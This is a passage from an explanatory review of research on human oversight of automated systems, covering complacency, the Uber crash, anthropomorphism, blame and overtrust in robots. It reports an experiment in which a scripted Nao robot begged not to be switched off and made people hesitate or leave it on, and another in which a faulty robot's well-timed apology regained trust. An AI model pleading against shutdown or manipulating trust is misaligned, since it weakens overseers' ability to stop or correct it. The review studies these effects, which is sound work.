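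Later researchers also compared people's checking with a standard, as Moray and Inagaki had asked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. They worked out which readings a person would need to inspect to verify each diagnosis, and found that participants inspected too few to know whether the aid was right. This standard is stricter than Moray and Inagaki's, since verifying every diagnosis may not be worth the time.

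The best rate of checking also depends on whose losses are counted. In the example with one fault every four hours, the best rate rises from two checks an hour to about 25 if missing a fault is as bad as doing 500 extra checks, rather than 50. An official who approves benefit decisions spends time on every check, but a claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. A rate that makes sense for the official can therefore be much too low for the claimant.

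### Is complacency a real explanation?

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on safety and human error, thinks the concept of complacency is itself flawed. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for science. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

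Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, applied the criticism to Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In an illustration of circular reasoning that Dekker borrowed from the researcher John Flach, the operator lost situation awareness because of complacency, and we know the operator was complacent because the operator lost situation awareness.

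Dekker worries more about how these terms are used outside the laboratory. US investigators used both ideas to explain why an airliner's crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, an accident that killed 49 people. Dekker also describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent. After an accident, anybody can point to something the operator should have noticed. Calling the failure to notice it "complacency" restates what went wrong as if that were the cause.

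British railways show how broadly people use the word "complacency". Aerossurance reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common category in an official analysis of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, and applied to 75% of them. In one near miss, a team walked back to work along a line that was open to trains because they had done so earlier without trouble. They agreed that complacency had played a part, but they had no automation to monitor. Aerossurance suggests that investigators may have been using the word as a convenient label.

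In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker's earlier criticisms. They argued that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports. They also held that these concepts are distinct from performance and open to refutation. Their abstract does not mention complacency, so it defends that concept only indirectly.

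The simulator experiments provide a more direct answer. They compared detection rates under controlled conditions, so the results didn't depend on judging participants' states of mind or knowing how a flight ended. People whose automation had constant reliability could have monitored it just as well as the others did. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* has since made the idea more precise with a computer model of how people perform with automation, though it acknowledges that the experimental findings had until then lacked a strong psychological theory. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), a review of the field, includes a diagram of why people use automation, with dotted arrows for links that experiments have not confirmed.

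The objection that no evidence could refute a claim of complacency is therefore wrong about the experiments, which can test whether people detect fewer failures when reliability is constant and they have other tasks. The objection has some merit for accident reports, because they have no comparison group and the claim that a particular pilot was complacent usually can't be tested. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe hidden mental states such as vigilance and trust as controversial and hard to measure directly, but useful in engineering models.

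Measuring behaviour has another advantage over asking people about their trust, because trust in automation often correlates weakly with dependence on it, according to slides for a 2021 talk, published by the US National Academies.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

An automated aid can fail by giving bad advice, as when a chatbot tells a tenant to stay in a burning building, or by giving no advice, as when a fire alarm stays silent during a fire. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the effects of these failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). They associate automation bias with bad advice and complacency with no advice, although other researchers, including Parasuraman and Manzey, also count failing to act when the aid gives no prompt as automation bias.

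Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process using an aid that was right several times in a row. The aid then failed for the first time, giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another no diagnosis. Both groups performed worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who received no advice took longer and made somewhat more errors, but many could still work out the answer.

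This experiment probably understates how badly missing warnings affect people who rely on background systems, which often fail silently. Participants were expecting a diagnosis, so when none came, they knew they had to manage without it. People in a building whose fire alarm has failed get no such cue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conversational systems, which give advice, are more dangerous than background systems.

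Wrong advice and missing advice also need different checks. A tenant given wrong advice has a particular claim to test, while someone checking for a missing fire warning has to keep looking for fires that nobody has mentioned. Training may not solve either problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

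### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

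Rafaela Vasquez's job in the driver's seat was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB found that she had spent much of the trip glancing down at a phone that was streaming a television programme, and had looked up only about a second before the crash. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

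Under the sampling formula, a driver who checked the road only occasionally could easily have looked up too late. Suppose the driver looks up at random, once every five seconds on average, and needs the last two of the 5.6 seconds to brake. A look would then be useful only in the first 3.6 seconds, and the chance of at least one look in that time is 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%. This estimate is generous, because it assumes the driver could see a pedestrian in the dark as early as the sensors did and would recognise the danger at once.

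A car is about as visible as an AI system can be, and Vasquez was sitting inside it as a trained operator whose only duty was to oversee it. Neither the car's form nor the stakes kept Vasquez's attention on the road. As in the simulator experiments, a second activity competed with monitoring, but Vasquez chose to use the phone, while the experimenters had assigned the fuel and tracking tasks. The case is also a single crash, investigated because somebody died, so it does not show how often other test drivers looked away without consequence or looked up in time.

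Uber had made oversight harder. It had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn, and it disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

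## When people attribute intention, mind and responsibility to a system

After the Uber crash, prosecutors could charge Vasquez or Uber, but not the car. People distinguish less sharply between humans and machines in conversation, when they call a laptop stubborn or think a chatbot was trying to please them. Psychologists call this attribution of human traits to things anthropomorphism. It can affect which mistakes overseers expect from a system, how willing they are to switch it off, and whom people blame when it does harm.

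### Why people see minds in machines

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains anthropomorphism by three factors. The first is that people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they apply that knowledge to things that resemble people. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this. The second is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. For example, calling a car stubborn gives the driver an explanation, though a poor one, of why it won't start. The third is the wish for company, and Epley and colleagues predict that people who lack connection to others will anthropomorphise more.

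People may attribute a mind to a system because it resembles a person, because they are lonely, or because they want to explain what it does. Only the resemblance is part of the system's form. Loneliness depends on the user, and the wish for an explanation depends largely on how the system behaves. A thermostat with no face or voice could therefore still seem wilful if it kept changing the temperature for no obvious reason. People also differ in how readily they anthropomorphise. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley measured this tendency in *Who Sees Human?* (2010) and found that it predicted how much moral concern, responsibility and trust a person gave to a nonhuman agent.

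People can also attribute one kind of mind to a thing and not another. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single point, such as which was more able to feel pain. The researchers found two groups of mental capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. The first, "experience", covers the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and the second, "agency", covers the capacity to think and act, including planning, memory and self-control.

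Each dimension was linked to a different moral judgement. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment if they caused a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum), while experience was only weakly related to punishment (0.22). They said they would find it more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85), and agency was only weakly related to this judgement (0.26). These correlations come from 13 characters, only one of them a machine, so they are a rough guide to how people judge AI.

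Applied to the three forms of AI, the two theories suggest the following predictions.

| Form | What suggests a mind | Blame, which follows agency | Reluctance to stop it, which follows experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Face, body, movement, often a voice | People partly blame the robot | Some people hesitate, especially if it seems afraid or in pain |
| Chatbot | Fluent language and apparent reasoning | People partly blame the chatbot | Little, unless it produces talk of feelings |
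| Unseen system | At most, unexpected behaviour | People blame a person or a company | None, if they can find the switch |

### What people attribute to each form

The prediction about blaming robots has some support. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie wrongly scored the student's performance in a scavenger hunt and withheld a $20 prize. Some students accused the robot of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

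With only 40 students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. TIME reported that people in another room were controlling Robovie, so it may have conversed better than a robot of that time could by itself. The comparison with a vending machine also can't show that Robovie's body made the difference, because the two differed in whether they could hold a conversation as well.

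Many people are unwilling to rule out that chatbots have experiences, even though chatbots have no body. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT in July 2023, and 67% attributed some possibility of consciousness to it, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024, and 57% attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, as reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025).

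The Live Science headline overstates these results. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, and anyone who chose 2 or more counted as seeing some possibility of consciousness. The median answer in the 2024 sample was 6. Most people allowed a small possibility that ChatGPT is conscious but did not believe that it is. The fall from 67% to 57% may not reflect a change in opinion, since Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed.

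The 2024 participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 specific mental states. They gave it an average of 59 out of 100 for those related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, but 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. If Gray and colleagues are right, people who see a chatbot this way should be more likely to blame it for a mistake than to feel bad about switching it off.

What a chatbot writes can affect how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression contributed more to a chatbot seeming conscious than apparent knowledge did, although the same cue made it seem more conscious to some people and less to others. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such a cue. This is awkward for designers, because admitting possible error is also one of the most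 useful ways to prompt a user to check the answer.

In the 2024 survey, using "social AI" (companion apps such as Replika) predicted higher ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness, while using ordinary chatbots or assistants such as Siri and Alexa did not. This fits the idea that people who want company see more minds in machines. But people who already think AI might be conscious may also be more interested in having an AI companion.

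People can't attribute a mind to a system they don't know exists, but they may still see intention in its effects. Some Facebook users who were unaware of the News Feed filter attributed its effects to a friend, while one who knew that something was selecting posts attributed the selection to the company.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, in which researchers summarise their own theory, offers a reason for the shift to the company. People mainly ask whether the AI itself is trustworthy when it appears to have a lot of agency, and whether its designer is when it appears to have little. On this view, someone whose learning thermostat overheats the house would probably complain about the manufacturer, while someone whose robot drops a plate may complain about the robot. The Facebook cases are consistent with this, but they come from small studies of one website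 that did not compare it with a robot or a chatbot.

### Expecting human mistakes

An overseer rarely has time to check everything, so it helps to know where errors are likely. Most people have a good idea of where to look in another person's work. They expect a colleague to make mistakes on hard problems, late in the day or in an unfamiliar subject, but not when spelling their own name.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that a person can often predict what ChatGPT will answer by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals. A user who tried to reason from the mathematics of the model instead would be unable to predict the answer.

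But the predictions are least reliable where an overseer most needs them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users took fluent language as a sign of understanding, even when the system's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. A person who explains a subject well has usually learned it, but a language model can produce an equally polished explanation that contains an elementary error.

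Suppose a reviewer has time to check 20 of the 100 statements in a report, of which 20 are difficult and 80 are easy. If a human expert wrote the report, it might contain four errors among the difficult statements and one among the easy ones, so checking the difficult statements would catch four of the five errors. An AI system might also make five errors but spread them evenly, with one in the difficult statements and four in the easy ones. Checking the difficult statements would then catch only one error, which is no better than checking 20 statements at random, even though the reviewer does the same amount of work and the report has the same number of errors.

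A robot's body can mislead people in a similar way. Someone may assume that a robot facing a puddle has detected it, because a person facing it would have seen it. With background systems, people are more likely to make the opposite mistake and expect the system to fail as a simple machine would. An ordinary thermostat usually fails by not working at all, but a learning thermostat can run perfectly while following a schedule it learned wrongly.

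### Trusting the advice of an apparent mind

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people rely more on a system if they think it has a mind. They asked their 410 participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their own. The labelled answers came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, about as often as the 410 participants' first choices. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

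Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more often. Those who attributed more feeling to it followed its advice slightly less often, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest this may be because an emotional adviser seems more volatile or biased. Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness correlated weakly with how much participants said they trusted its advice in general (0.25), but had a very weak negative correlation with how often they took it (−0.10). The task was a factual quiz, and perceived feelings might matter more when someone asks a chatbot about a relationship.

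The INSEAD researchers also argue that apparent agency can reduce trust. People dislike betrayal, and a system that seems able to choose also seems able to betray them. Giving a self-driving car a name and a voice could therefore make it appear more capable but also make a failure feel worse. If the fear of betrayal outweighs the apparent capability, a feature meant to increase trust will lower it. The argument, published in the *Academy of Management Review*, is based on a theoretical model, not an experiment. Other researchers have found that names and voices increase trust in self-driving cars, so the model is more useful as a warning that such features can lower trust than as a prediction that they usually will.

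Less trust can be good for oversight. INSEAD Knowledge points out that where people rely on AI too much, as in some medical uses, designers could make them more cautious by changing how much agency a system appears to have.

### Reluctance to switch a robot off

Overseers who recognise an error still have to be willing to act. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot's behaviour can make people less willing to switch it off. Their 85 participants each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao was chatty and told jokes with half of the participants, and was polite and stuck to the task with the others. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch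 the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, Nao begged them not to and said that it was scared.

| Robot's response | Left it on | Tried to switch it off | Average hesitation of those who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begged to stay on | 13 of 43 (30%) | 30 | 10.0 seconds |
| No objection | 1 of 42 (2%) | 41 | 4.7 seconds |

The plea changed the share of people who switched Nao off by 28 percentage points, though given the sample size the true difference is probably between about 13 and 42 points. Nao's earlier friendliness had no significant effect on whether people switched it off. People who heard the plea from the businesslike version hesitated longest, at 14.4 seconds on average. Horstmann and colleagues think the emotional outburst clashed with the impression these people had already formed.

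Some participants said they left the robot on because they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, as Gray and colleagues' findings about experience would suggest. Others did so because they were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or had the choice. The 30% therefore includes people who may not have attributed any feelings to Nao.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they lost nothing by leaving the robot on. Nao had made no mistake and was endangering nobody. An instruction to switch it off might also have overcome their reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which every participant obeyed when told to give a robot the maximum electric shock, or to smash a small one with a hammer. A trained operator with a clear duty to stop a faulty machine may act more like those participants than like a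 student who is free to choose. Even so, a delay can matter, since the plea added about five seconds on average and the Uber car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The experiment is also better evidence about the effect of pleading than about the effect of having a body. Every participant met the same humanoid robot, so the results don't show whether a written plea from a chatbot would have worked as well. Background software normally makes no plea, and people who want to stop it are more likely to have trouble finding the control.

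Even in the laboratory, people had trouble using Nao's power button, which they had to hold down. The experimenters had shown everyone the button. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, several needed help and 35 needed more than one attempt, which is more than the number who gave in to its plea.

### Blaming the machine

People might assign blame for an accident differently depending on whether the system looks or sounds human. Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Cardiff University in *“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants*, using online videos of a simulated self-driving car. As the car starts to overtake a parked bus, a pedestrian steps out from in front of the bus, breaking the UK's Highway Code. The car cannot stop in time, and the pedestrian suffers minor injuries.

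Some participants saw a Nao robot in the corner of the screen, as if it were on the dashboard, and others saw no robot. In both groups, the car's assistant spoke conversationally ("we are", "I am"), gave impersonal information ("the vehicle is") or stayed silent. Participants then rated how much they blamed the system driving the car, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Blame on the car |
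|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 296 | The assistant kept announcing that it was looking for chances to overtake | The robot made no difference; impersonal information led to less blame than silence |
| 2 | 199 | The assistant sounded more cautious | The robot made no difference overall, but a silent robot led to more blame than silence without a robot |
| 3 | 192 | The car first dealt safely with a stopped bus on four occasions | Neither the robot nor the speech made a difference |

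The first experiment was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d of about 0.5). The robot is therefore unlikely to have had a strong general effect on blame, though the experiment could have missed a weak one. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that the silent robot in the second experiment attracted blame because it looked like equipment that had failed. That is plausible, since a robot that is meant to give information but gives none seems not to be working properly. But the effect did not appear in the other two experiments, and with so many comparisons it could be due to chance.

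The results for trust were equally mixed. In the third experiment, participants trusted the car more each time it dealt safely with a stopped bus. Their trust fell sharply after the accident, and it fell further with a conversational robot than with the same speech and no robot, as the betrayal theory predicts. In the second experiment, however, a conversational robot led to higher trust after the accident on one of three measures.

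These results are little evidence about a robot that causes harm with its own body, because participants saw the robot only on video, where it commented while other software drove the car. Participants also rated how much the car and the pedestrian were to blame, but not the manufacturer, so the experiments could not show whether a human-like assistant draws blame away from the company. People who write about military robots worry about that possibility, and TIME wrote in its report on Robovie that if robots are to blame, then essentially nobody is.

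### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over the machine. Elish (2019) developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* from a few well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

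In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the plane to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. US rules encourage this focus by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

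Elish also includes the Uber crash as an example. Soon after it, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The crash fits the idea less well than the other examples because Vasquez could have put the phone away, whatever Uber's failings.

Unseen systems might seem especially likely to produce moral crumple zones, because people can blame only those they know about. Someone who is wrongly refused benefits, and doesn't know about the software behind the decision, can blame the official who signed the letter but not the software's maker. The official may have had no more control over the decision than the operators at Three Mile Island had over the water level.

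In one of Elish's own cases, however, the operators were not blamed. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that a dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons for this. The technicians could not have known about the fault except through patients' reports of pain, and the public did not hear of the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the cause.

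The Therac-25 case suggests that a hidden fault can protect the operator from blame only after someone finds it. Until then, the person nearest to the harm is the obvious suspect. At Three Mile Island, the operators could see that something was wrong but not what it was, so they seemed responsible even though they lacked the information to act correctly.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a concept, and they differ in many ways besides how visible the system was, including the technology, the number of victims and the speed of the news coverage. They cannot show how often moral crumple zones occur or whether hiding a system makes them more common. An experiment could test the effect of hiding a system. Every participant would get the same description of an official wrongly refusing someone benefits, and the official's actual control would stay the same, but only some participants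 would learn that software had recommended the decision.

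## Robots with human-like bodies

In each of the Robovie and Nao experiments, all participants met the same humanoid robot, so the experiments could not show how much its human-like body mattered. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, that compared robots that look or move like people with plainer ones. Human-like features increased trust by d = 0.73, which means that a person who met the more human-like robot would report more trust than a person who met the plainer one about 70% of the time. But human-like features did not reliably improve how well people did tasks with the robot or how safe they felt near it.

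*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) cites another meta-analysis with a similar result for trust. The meta-analysis covered 108 samples and about 11,000 people who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in service businesses.

However, trust ratings do not measure whether people check a robot's work, and higher trust is not an improvement in itself. If two robots make the same errors but people trust one more because it has a face, their trust in at least one of them does not match its reliability. The extra trust helps people who had underrated a good robot, but it harms those who already trusted a bad one too much.

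### Where people look

A worker can catch a robot arm picking up the wrong part only by looking at the arm or the part. In *Impact of Anthropomorphic Robot Design on Trust and Attention in Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Onnasch and Hildebrandt had people work with an industrial robot that had either a human-like or a plain design. The human-like design drew people's eyes away from where the work was happening. It did not increase their trust, and they rated the human-like robot as less reliable. People relied on both designs about equally while the robot worked faultlessly, but after it failed, reliance fell more steeply for the human-like design.

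The distraction is clearly bad for oversight, but the steeper fall in reliance could be good or bad. A worker who inspects every part after one failure will catch more errors if the robot has developed a fault, but will waste time if the failure was a one-off. The robot's appearance doesn't show which is true, so it's hard to justify reacting differently to the two designs.

Roesler and Onnasch (2020), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, made a smaller change to a robot's appearance. Their 44 participants, mostly students, worked with Sawyer, an industrial robot with one arm and a screen roughly where a head would be. For some participants, the screen showed moving eyes, and the instructions introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom. The others saw the manufacturer's logo and read instructions that described the robot as a tool, with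 technical specifications. Sawyer appeared to inspect boxes of Lego bricks before handing them over. The participants then assembled the bricks and checked the result. The first eight boxes were correct, but two of the next eight contained a brick of the wrong colour.

Participants rated the robot with eyes as 74% reliable and the one with the logo as 83% reliable, although the two performed identically. After the wrong bricks, average trust in the robot fell from 80% to 73%, but participants did not spend longer assembling and checking. They took 28% less time after the eight correct boxes than at the start, and slightly less again at the end, with no significant difference in time between the two designs. Roesler and Onnasch attribute the faster times mainly to practice, which could have hidden some extra checking. The experiment did not measure how many of the wrong bricks participants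 caught.

Roesler and Onnasch suggest that the cartoonish eyes made Sawyer look less like a precise tool, which may explain the lower ratings. A more human appearance may not explain them, because participants rated both versions as about equally human-like.

### Eyes that show where the robot will move

Eyes on a robot can be useful if they show what it is about to do. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, tested this with the robot Sawyer in an experiment with 42 people and repeated it with another 42. Sawyer's arm reached for one of six coloured squares, and participants had to predict which one as quickly as they could. The faster they answered, the more time they had for a memory task that followed. Sawyer's screen showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or nothing, and each experiment assigned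 14 people to each version. Partway through, the eyes and arrows indicated the wrong square on two movements in a row.

| Result (first experiment; repeat) | Eyes | Arrows | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until first look at the correct square | 2.5 s; 2.5 s | 2.9 s; 2.6 s | 3.3 s; 3.0 s |
| Time until correct prediction | 3.7 s; 3.6 s | 4.1 s; 3.8 s | 4.4 s; 4.1 s |
| Looks at the screen, per six movements | 15.9; 14.8 | 12.9; 12.5 | 3.4; 4.0 |
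| Looks at the arm, per six movements | 20.2; 18.4 | 23.6; 25.3 | 30.5; 24.8 |
| People who noticed the wrong cues | 13 of 14; 11 of 14 | 12 of 14; 11 of 14 | No cues to notice |

The eyes helped people find the target sooner, but people who saw them looked at the arm less often than those who saw a blank screen, by about a third in the first experiment and a quarter in the repeat. They were partly watching the robot's cues about what it would do instead of what it did, which saves time as long as the two agree. When they disagreed, both groups with cues slowed down, and in the repeat the people who saw eyes began looking at the arm more often, a sensible response to cues that had just been wrong. Their predictions got faster again as the cues became correct.

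Trust also fell after the wrong cues, and it fell more with eyes than with arrows. On a five-point scale, the drops were 1.4 and 1.0 points in the first experiment, and 1.3 and 0.8 in the repeat. This matches the direction of Onnasch and Hildebrandt's result. However, the statistical tests compared all three groups together, including people with a blank screen who saw no wrong cues, so they do not show that wrong cues from eyes reduce trust more than wrong cues from arrows.

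Unlike most research on human-like robots, these experiments counted how many people noticed an error. Across both experiments, 24 of the 28 people in the eyes group noticed, as did 23 of the 28 in the arrows group. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. An experimenter would need about 138 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 65% in the share who notice.

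How the experimenters presented the cues seems to have mattered much more than whether the cues looked like eyes. In an earlier experiment with Sawyer by the same group, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, 9 of 28 people (32%) noticed the wrong cues, compared with 84% in the two later experiments. The researchers had not told participants that the cues predicted the robot's movements, and many participants reported hardly using them. For the later experiments, the researchers explained and demonstrated the cues, made the directions easier to tell apart and kept the eyes or arrows fixed on the target. They made these changes at the same time, so the explanation alone may not account for the improvement.

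The earlier experiment also shows that trust ratings can be a poor guide to a robot's errors. Trust fell after a block in which the robot made no mistakes and rose after the block with the wrong cues. The researchers suspect that people at first mistook the arm's curved path for a fault and then got used to it. One participant thought the robot was "faking" a movement towards the wrong square, although it was only moving as its joints allowed.

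Experiments disagree on whether eyes help people work with a robot. *The robot eyes don't have it* reports marginally higher trust but lower performance when a collaborative robot had eyes, nearly the reverse of what Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch found. Roesler and Onnasch distinguish between human-like features that help people predict a robot's actions and those that don't. On that view, people have no reason to look at eyes that are only decorative.

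### Following a robot out of a fire

A robot that hands over Lego bricks can do little harm if people trust it too much. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested how people respond to a robot when they think they are in danger. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know what the experiment was about. The robot guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly, for example by entering the wrong room and travelling in a circle twice before finding the right one.

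While a participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now lit with red lights, using white "arms" to point to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had entered through also had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot.

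Even with only 26 people, this result implies that at least about 87% of similar people would follow the robot in the same situation. For people like the 13 who had just seen it perform badly, the minimum is about 75%. The bad performance could therefore have deterred as many as a quarter of people from following the robot without the experiment detecting it.

The researchers then tested what would make people stop following the robot, using the other 16 of their 42 volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. People still followed its directions in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. This time people questioned it, but some still went where it pointed. Most did not leave the way they had come in, though some of them may have waited or looked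 for another exit instead of following the robot's directions.

There are good reasons to doubt that the main result shows a dangerous lack of oversight. The exit at the back was real, so the 26 people who went towards it had not missed an error. Their usual way out also led into a hallway full of smoke. The robot had got lost on the way to a meeting, but that is weak evidence that it would point to an exit that did not exist. Only the version with the dark room tested whether people would reject a wrong instruction when it mattered, and few people took part in it.

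The participants also knew they were in a university experiment, even if they did not know its purpose. Some may have assumed the staff would not let them be harmed, or that following the robot was still part of the task, since an experimenter had asked them to follow it minutes earlier. Roesler and Onnasch raise a similar doubt about a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, in which a robot's errors made people rate it as less reliable but did not make them less willing to cooperate with it. Among other things, the robot asked them to pour orange juice into a plant. People who would not do that at home may do it in a laboratory because the experimenter seems to want it.

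People sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. In its study, a robot got all 26 people to go against that habit. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. The title on its side may have encouraged this.

The experiment is better evidence about robots as guides than about human-like bodies. The robot had pointers for arms but otherwise looked little like a person. The experiment also didn't test the same directions from a flashing arrow or a loudspeaker, so a bright, moving arrow might have worked equally well.

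### Simulated emergencies

People were less forgiving of a robot's mistakes when they met it on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) simulated evacuations with a virtual maze in which participants chose whether to use a robot as a guide. In a navigation task where the robot's performance affected how much risk participants faced, trust fell significantly after a single failure.

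Wagner (2016) describes a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants in which the robot tried to regain trust after a mistake by apologising, promising to do better or giving more reasons to trust it. Each could work if the robot did it when it next asked for the person's trust, but none worked immediately after the mistake. An apology could help a person who would otherwise ignore a working robot, but a faulty robot that apologises at the right moment could also regain people's trust while remaining just as likely to send them the wrong way.

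Participants in the staged fire had no crowd to follow, but an evacuee may see other people going a different way from the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) placed participants in a simulated emergency in which a crowd of animated characters went one way and the robot pointed another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

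The difference between the staged fire and the simulations could have two explanations. People may find it harder to disobey a robot that is physically in front of them, or they may have responded to the danger, since the smoke and alarm were real to them while people at a computer could take a wrong turning without any risk. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the robot's presence and the apparent danger independently, for example by showing the robot on a screen in the smoky hallway.

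### Mistakes in conversation with Pepper

An experiment with a much more human-like robot found that people do turn away from one that makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people respond when Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, behaves badly. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half talked to an animated Pepper, which made eye contact, nodded and gestured, and the other half to a Pepper that followed the same script without moving. A hidden operator controlled both.

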